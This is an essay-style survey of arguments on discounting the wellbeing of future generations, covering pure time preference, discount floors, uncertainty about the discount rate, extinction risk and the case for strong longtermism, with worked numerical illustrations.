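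| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How does a death from pollution in 100 years compare with one next year? | 64% said they were equally bad |
| Is it better to save 300 lives in this generation, or 100 in each of three generations? | 80% chose 100 in each |
| How many lives saved in 100 years would match 100 lives saved this year? | The median answer was 324 |
| Is it better to save 55 lives now and 105 in 25 years, or 100 now and 50 in 25 years? | 54% chose 100 now and 50 later |

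According to Lloyd, the question about pollution is about which outcome is worse, and people can think two deaths equally bad while having a stronger duty to prevent one of them. The question about three generations involves equality, which can outweigh nearness in time without making it irrelevant. The answers to the other two questions suggest discounting. A median of 324 corresponds to a discount rate of about 1.2% a year. The programme that saves 100 lives now saves ten fewer lives in total, so anyone who chose it purely because of timing must discount by at least 0.8% a year.

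Frederick warned that such questions may suggest to people that later lives ought to count for less, and that people may doubt whether the later lives would be saved. Lloyd agrees that one study can't settle the matter. Lloyd's reading also creates a problem for economists who want a positive δ, because if most people think the two deaths equally bad but feel a stronger duty to prevent the earlier one, their views support a δ of zero in a value function that ranks outcomes.

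Lloyd also considers whether these intuitions come from a failure of imagination. People picture their own distant futures less vividly than their near ones, which may explain some of their impatience. But it isn't obvious that they picture 5,000 strangers today more vividly than 6,000 similar strangers in seventy years.

### Why time itself might matter

Many philosophers think that people have special obligations to family, friends and fellow citizens. Lloyd argues that nearness in time can create such obligations too, because people who are close in time share responsibility for many of the same events. The woman in the bunker can influence only what happens from now on. The people of the first town will still be able to influence nearly all of that in five days, but in seventy years the people of the second town won't be able to change anything that happened in the decades between. The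 overlap doesn't depend on where people live, so the argument doesn't weaken the duty to save people who are far away.

Lloyd admits that he can't yet define the degree of overlap, partly because space and time may have no limits. The argument also works only between beings who have moral duties, since a being without duties has no responsibilities to share. That presumably excludes newborn babies. But someone who would save the first town seems to have no reason to change their mind if both towns contained only babies, so the overlap probably doesn't explain the intuition.

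Mogensen considers a related tie, between people who live through the same recessions, wars and elections, and concludes that any reasons it creates must be very weak. Overlap seems an even weaker tie, because it doesn't require shared experience.

Like Mogensen, Lloyd rejects a constant discount rate. At 1.5% a year, saving one person today would take priority over saving a billion people about 1,400 years from now. Lloyd finds it extremely implausible that one life could take priority over a billion at any distance in time, so he thinks the weight given to future people should never fall below some minimum. The analogy with special obligations explains why. A stranger lacks the special claims of a friend, but we still have a general duty to save strangers, and we have the same duty to people so far in the future that nearness in time adds nothing to it.

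Lloyd and Mogensen disagree about how low the floor can be. Lloyd finds it reasonably plausible that the duty to save one person tomorrow is more than slightly stronger than the duty to save 500 people in a million years, which would put the floor below Mogensen's 1/500. Lloyd's number also rests on intuition, although much of the far future's value depends on it.

Lloyd also differs from Parfit on harm. Some people he has spoken to think that the duty not to kill weakens faster with time than the duty to save. They would refuse to kill one stranger today to save a certain number of others, but would accept the same trade if all the deaths were fifty years away. Lloyd leaves open whether they are right. If they are, the case for cutting emissions is weaker, because the harm from emissions would get a steeper discount than failures to help.

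### Time or social distance

People who seem to discount for time may really be discounting for social distance, a possibility that bears on both views. Greene (2023), in *Social bias, not time bias*, proposes replacing the idea of time preference with that of social preference in debates about future people. On this account, time bias concerns when a person's own pleasures and pains occur, whereas a choice between generations concerns other people's lives.

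Law, Amormino and colleagues tested a similar idea in *Social discounting outpredicts temporal discounting in intergenerational judgment*, a preregistered study with 5,801 participants. How people discounted for social distance predicted their judgements about future generations better than how they discounted for time. This psychological finding can't show that either kind of discounting is justified, but it weakens the bunker case as evidence for Robust Temporalism. People may favour the first town because its residents feel closer to them, even though Lloyd lets the two towns be almost identical.

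Greene's proposal fits better with Mogensen's view, which already rests on relationships. It also brings back the comparison with living strangers, because if social distance is a good reason to give people in 2126 half weight, it is an equally good reason to give half weight to anyone alive today who is just as distant from us.

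## What discounting does to the value of the long-term future and of preventing catastrophe

A constant rate of pure time preference leaves the far future with almost no weight. Toby Ord points out in *Robust Longterm Comparisons* (2024) that, at a δ of 1%, damage that starts in 500 years and lasts for a billion years is less bad than one year of the same damage today. With a discount floor such as Mogensen's 1/500, the far future's weight depends on how long humanity is likely to last.

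### Time preference and extinction risk together

A simple illustration, cruder than the models in the literature, shows how δ and the extinction rate h combine. Suppose that population and wellbeing stay at today's level for as long as humanity survives. The weight on wellbeing falls at δ a year, and the chance that anyone is alive falls at h a year. Measured in present years (one present year is all the wellbeing in the world this year), the expected value of the future is

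V = ∫ e^(−(δ+h)t) dt = 1/(δ + h)

If h is 0.1%, Stern's figure, the future is worth 1,000 present years when δ is zero and 62.5 when δ is 1.5%.

Now add the floor, so that the weight on wellbeing starts at 1 and sinks towards 1/500:

Δ(t) = 1/500 + (499/500)e^(−0.015t)

The second term fades as before. The first lasts as long as humanity does, so it adds (1/500)/h to the total.

| Extinction rate (h) | δ = 0 | δ = 1.5% | δ = 1.5% at first, with a floor of 1/500 |
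|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 1,000 | 62.5 | 64 |
| 0.01% a year | 10,000 | 66 | 86 |
| 0.001% a year | 100,000 | 67 | 266 |
| 0.0001% a year | 1,000,000 | 67 | 2,067 |

At Stern's extinction rate, the floor adds only two years. It contributes more than half of the total once the annual extinction rate, h, is below about 0.003%, or one in 33,000.

A much larger population would have a similar effect. If h stays at 0.1% but the population becomes a thousand times larger 500 years from now, everything after that date is worth about 1,230 present years with the floor and 21 without it. So someone who discounts for kinship can still think the far future matters most, but only if they expect extinction risk to become very low or populations very large.

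### Why the extinction rate is not a kind of time preference

Although δ and h enter the formula in the same way, policy can change h but not how much a person's wellbeing is worth. If a planner treats Stern's 0.1% as a fixed part of the discount rate, a policy that makes extinction less likely appears to have no benefit.

Suppose a policy permanently halves h, from 0.1% to 0.05%. If δ is zero, the value of the future rises from 1,000 to 2,000 years of the world's present wellbeing, a gain of 1,000 years. If δ is 1.5%, it rises from 62.5 to 64.5, a gain of two years. A planner can calculate either gain only by keeping h separate from δ.

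Beard and Kaczmarek argue in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference* that a planner may discount for background risk, which the planner's choice does not affect, but must count all the wellbeing that extinction would destroy as a loss when the choice itself changes the risk.

They also claim that pure time preference weakens the case for preventing extinction only slightly. That is hard to reconcile with the illustration, in which a δ of 1.5% removes 94% of the value of the future at Stern's extinction rate. More plausibly, they claim that pure time preference makes it more important that humanity has a future at all, relative to making a distant future as good as possible. At the same extinction rate (h = 0.1%), doubling everyone's wellbeing from 2526 onwards is worth 61% as much as avoiding certain extinction today if δ is zero, but only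 0.03% as much if δ is 1.5%.

The comparison comes out differently when the improvement starts now. Ord considers a risky technology that would multiply wellbeing at every future date by k if humanity survived its introduction. If the chance of survival is s and the future is otherwise worth V, taking the risk is worth s·k·V. The gamble breaks even when

s·k·V = V, so s = 1/k

The discount rate affects only V, which cancels out. Population size and all later extinction risk also cancel out, as long as the choice doesn't change them. Ord found this result by generalising a model that the economist Charles Jones used to weigh the benefits of advanced AI against the risk of extinction. On these assumptions, a technology that made life ten times better would be worth a 90% chance of extinction, which Ord finds disconcerting. He adds that there may be a safer way to get the same technology. The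 discount rate matters again if waiting for a safer way is an option, because years of delay must then be weighed against the lower risk.

### What the Ramsey equation leaves out

The Ramsey equation can't give the value of survival, even with the right δ, because it applies only to small changes in consumption and takes the population as given. Extinction would prevent future people from existing rather than slightly reduce their consumption.

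Greaves thinks the standard framework can still provide some information about large policies. Suppose deeper cuts in emissions make the future better up to some point and worse beyond it. Testing a slightly deeper cut then shows whether a proposed policy goes too far or not far enough, though not by how much. Greaves leaves open whether climate policy meets this condition. To measure a large change, a planner has to put each whole history into the value function and compare the totals, as Stern's review tried to do.

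Those totals depend on how good it is to be alive at a given level of consumption, which does not appear in the Ramsey equation. For example, the utility function u(c) = K − 1/c has an η of 2. The constant K does not affect the good done by an extra unit of consumption, so it does not affect r. But if everyone consumes one unit, each person's wellbeing is 1 when K is 2 and 4 when K is 5. With the higher K, it is worth giving up four times as much consumption for the same small reduction in extinction risk, so two economists could agree on δ, η and g but disagree about how much to give up.

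They could also disagree about whether additional lives make a history better. The usual value function multiplies average wellbeing by the number of people, which implies that adding good lives does make a history better. Schmidt and Barrett (2023) note in *Longtermist Political Philosophy* that some views in population ethics deny this, and that on those views the effects of extinction, apart from those on people now living, may be neutral or even good. Beard and Kaczmarek suggest that someone who cares only about people alive today should replace h with the death rate, which was about 0.8% a year in 2021.

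The GPI paper *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change*, by Aurélie Méjean, Antonin Pottier and colleagues, applies this to climate policy. They argue that if warming could cause extinction, the most relevant choice may be between present consumption and the existence of future generations, rather than between present and future consumption, so they include the risk of extinction in their climate model. This risk can reverse how expected growth affects the case for cutting emissions. Growth weakens the case if emissions only make descendants somewhat poorer, because those descendants are expected to be rich. But if emissions threaten their existence, growth can strengthen the case, because the lives lost would be good and prosperous, at least on a view that counts additional lives as valuable.

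Two of the co-authors, Marc Fleurbaey and Stéphane Zuber, had earlier challenged the assumption that the beneficiaries of climate policy will be richer than those who pay for it. Greaves reports their view that the relevant comparison is between the worst-off people who might benefit and the best-off people who might pay. On that comparison, the beneficiaries are poorer and the discount rate is negative.

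### Averaging over uncertain rates

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 1998 that uncertainty about the discount rate is itself a reason to use a lower rate for the distant future.

Suppose the right discount rate is either 1% or 5%, with equal odds. Weitzman averages the discount factors. For a pound in 100 years, the factors are 0.368 and 0.007, and their average, 0.187, is equivalent to a constant rate of about 1.7%. For a pound in 500 years, the equivalent rate is about 1.1%. As with the weighted sum of rival theories, the effective rate keeps falling over longer horizons towards the lowest possible rate, here 1%.

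Christian Gollier pointed out in 2004 that averaging future values instead of present values gives the opposite result. Over 100 years, a pound grows to £2.72 at 1% and to £148 at 5%. The average is about £76, which matches a constant rate of 4.3%. Over longer periods the effective rate rises towards 5%. The two methods can therefore give different answers about the same project. A project that costs 10 pence now and returns a pound in a century is worthwhile under Weitzman's method, because the pound is worth nearly 19 pence today, but not under Gollier's, because 10 pence invested elsewhere would grow to £7.56 on average.

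Economists made progress on the puzzle by going back to expected value. As Greaves explains, a project is worthwhile if the expected good done by its payoff exceeds the expected good lost by paying for it:

(payoff) × E[good done by a pound then] > (cost) × E[good done by a pound now]

Here E means the average over the possible cases. Neither method follows this rule in general, because each averages a ratio of the two quantities. Weitzman's method gives the right answer if a pound does the same amount of good today in every case, and Gollier's does if a pound does the same amount of good at the later date in every case. People know far more about today's standard of living than about the standard a century from now, so Weitzman's condition is the more natural one. Greaves reports a widespread consensus that something like Weitzman's conclusion is right, though economists still disagree about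 why and under what conditions.

When we average the discount weights implied by different possible rates, the weight of the far future depends on the lowest rate with any chance of being correct. If that rate is 1%, the effective rate never falls below 1%, and people 10,000 years from now still count for practically nothing. But if there is a 10% chance that δ, the rate of pure time preference, should be zero, the average weight never falls below 1/10, a floor fifty times higher than Mogensen's. This method treats moral disagreement like uncertainty about facts, as Weitzman did when he averaged the opinions of 2,160 economists. Much of the later work covers only uncertainty about facts.

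Schmidt and Barrett say that the discount rates Mogensen's and Weitzman's arguments support are too low to threaten longtermism. This is true for Weitzman's argument if a rate of zero has a reasonable chance of being correct, but for Mogensen's only if humanity is likely to last a very long time or grow very large.

### Strong longtermism and a zero rate

Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue in *The case for strong longtermism* that in the most important decisions people now face, the options that are near-best overall are also near-best for the far future, and do much more good there than in the near future. They define the far future as everything after about a century from now. In their main calculations, they measure value by total wellbeing, which makes δ zero, and rank options by expected value.

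Their main estimate is that, on average across the possibilities, at least 10²⁴ people or other beings with similar moral status will live in the future. It rests on small chances that humanity settles space or that conscious digital minds come to exist. They also try lower estimates of 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴. The lowest corresponds to 10 billion lives a century on Earth for a million years. Even that average requires an extinction rate of around 0.0001% a year, as in the last row of the earlier table, or something like a one-in-a-thousand chance of lasting a billion years. At Stern's extinction rate of 0.1% a year, the expected number would be about 10¹¹.

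Their benchmark is distributing bednets against malaria, which saves about 0.025 lives per $100. They then estimate how many future lives society would add, or do the equivalent of saving, by spending the same $100 on reducing various risks.

| Use of $100 | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preventing extinction-level pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
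| Making artificial superintelligence safer | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

On the lowest estimate, only the AI work beats bednets. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence supports the AI figures. They assume that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is at least 0.1% and that $1 billion would prevent 1% of such catastrophes.

A discount floor of 1/500 divides every figure in the table by about 500, because nearly all the lives are distant enough to be discounted to the floor. This changes only one of the nine comparisons with bednets. On the middle estimate, asteroid detection falls from 0.3 lives to 0.0006, which puts it below bednets.

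A constant δ reduces the value of the long-term future far more. With 10 billion lives a century on Earth and a δ of 1%, all future people count for as much as 10 billion people today. The AI work is then worth 0.01 future lives per $100, less than half as much as bednets. Greaves and MacAskill also consider a future in which humanity settles the Solar System and has 10¹⁹ lives a century. The AI work would still beat bednets if humanity were sure to reach that size within about 2,000 years, but not if it took much longer.

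Even with a δ of zero, the argument applies only to what society should do next. Greaves and MacAskill are unsure whether strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent 10% of its income on the best projects for the far future. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney likewise think the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of the view, and reach no firm conclusion about whether a more expansive form is right.

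### If extinction risk stays high

The philosopher David Thorstad challenges the claim that preventing extinction has astronomical value, and he does so without discounting future wellbeing. His GPI paper *High risk, low reward* starts with a model in which every century of human life has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r.

Anyone who survives this century can expect a total of v/r, counting this century. If a policy cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, the chance of surviving rises by f·r. So the policy is worth

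f·r × v/r = f·v

Halving the risk of catastrophe for one century is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Removing this century's risk entirely is worth only one century. A policy that removes a fixed amount of risk, such as one percentage point, is worth a tenth as much when the risk is 20% as when it is 2%. High risk makes survival less valuable because a later catastrophe will probably end humanity anyway.

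Thorstad then makes the model more favourable to longtermism. If r is 20% and the value of a century grows with the square of the number of centuries from now, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 4.5 present centuries. If the value of a century stays constant instead, cutting the risk by 10% in every century is worth five ninths of a present century.

The result changes if humanity is in a "time of perils", in which risk is high now but soon becomes very low. Suppose risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.01% a century after that. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth 160 centuries, or 16 if the later risk is 0.1%. If the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries, the cut is worth about a tenth of a century with either later risk. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. Spending heavily on survival makes sense if the danger lasts only for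 the weekend, but if it lasts all year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do and might do better to enjoy the time they have.

Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting risk to fall. One comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, in which rich societies shift resources from consumption to safety because extra consumption benefits them less and less. Thorstad replies that the largest risks come from new technology rather than consumption, and that governments don't spend the ideal amount on safety. Another is that settling other planets would protect humanity. It would protect against asteroids, but for a long time it would do less against engineered diseases, which people could carry with them. He leaves aside the argument that advanced AI might end the dangerous period.

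Thorstad's critics answer that nobody can be confident enough that risk will stay high. One reply, *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, objects that his argument works only if there is almost no chance of risk falling to almost zero. Calculations in Thorstad's own model support this objection. Suppose there is a 99% chance that risk stays at 20% a century forever, and a 1% chance that it falls to one in a million after two centuries. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth about 160 centuries, and nearly all of that value comes from the 1% chance. Wilkinson's *How to neglect the long term*, another GPI paper, also sides against Thorstad and cites a 2023 counter-argument by Chappell as persuasive.

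Another reply, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thinks Stern's 0.1% is at least ten times too high. If annual extinction rates of 0.1% and 0.01% are equally likely, the future is worth 5,500 present years on average when δ is zero. A single rate of about 0.018% would give the same value, so the lower estimate dominates, just as the lower discount rate does in Weitzman's argument.

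These replies show that Thorstad's conclusion depends on how likely lasting safety is, and even a 1% chance is large enough to matter. But they also make the value of preventing extinction depend on a scenario for which there is little evidence. Thorstad suggests that opponents of longtermism could rely on high extinction risk instead of pure time preference. They could then avoid claiming that later people matter less, but they would have to revise their view if the risk turned out to be temporary.

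### Preventing catastrophe for people alive today

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue in a GPI paper that the interests of people now alive can justify government spending to prevent catastrophes, so governments may not need a view about the far future to justify it. Thorstad accepts that some projects may be cheap enough to justify this way, and says his models do little to challenge them.

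The discount rate matters much less here, because the benefits arrive within present people's lifetimes. Even at a δ of 1.5%, wellbeing twenty years from now keeps 74% of its weight. A project's value depends mainly on how much it costs for each life it saves. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI, spending $1 billion lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points. If the catastrophe would otherwise kill 8 billion people now alive, that saves 80,000 lives on average, at $12,500 each. This is about three times the cost of saving a life with bednets, but rich countries often spend far more to prevent a death among their own citizens.

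Their pandemic figures are much less favourable. Spending $250 billion to cut a 1-in-22,000 risk by 1% saves about 3,600 present lives on average, at roughly $69 million each. That estimate counts only extinction-level pandemics, but the money would go on stronger healthcare systems, which would also save lives in smaller outbreaks.
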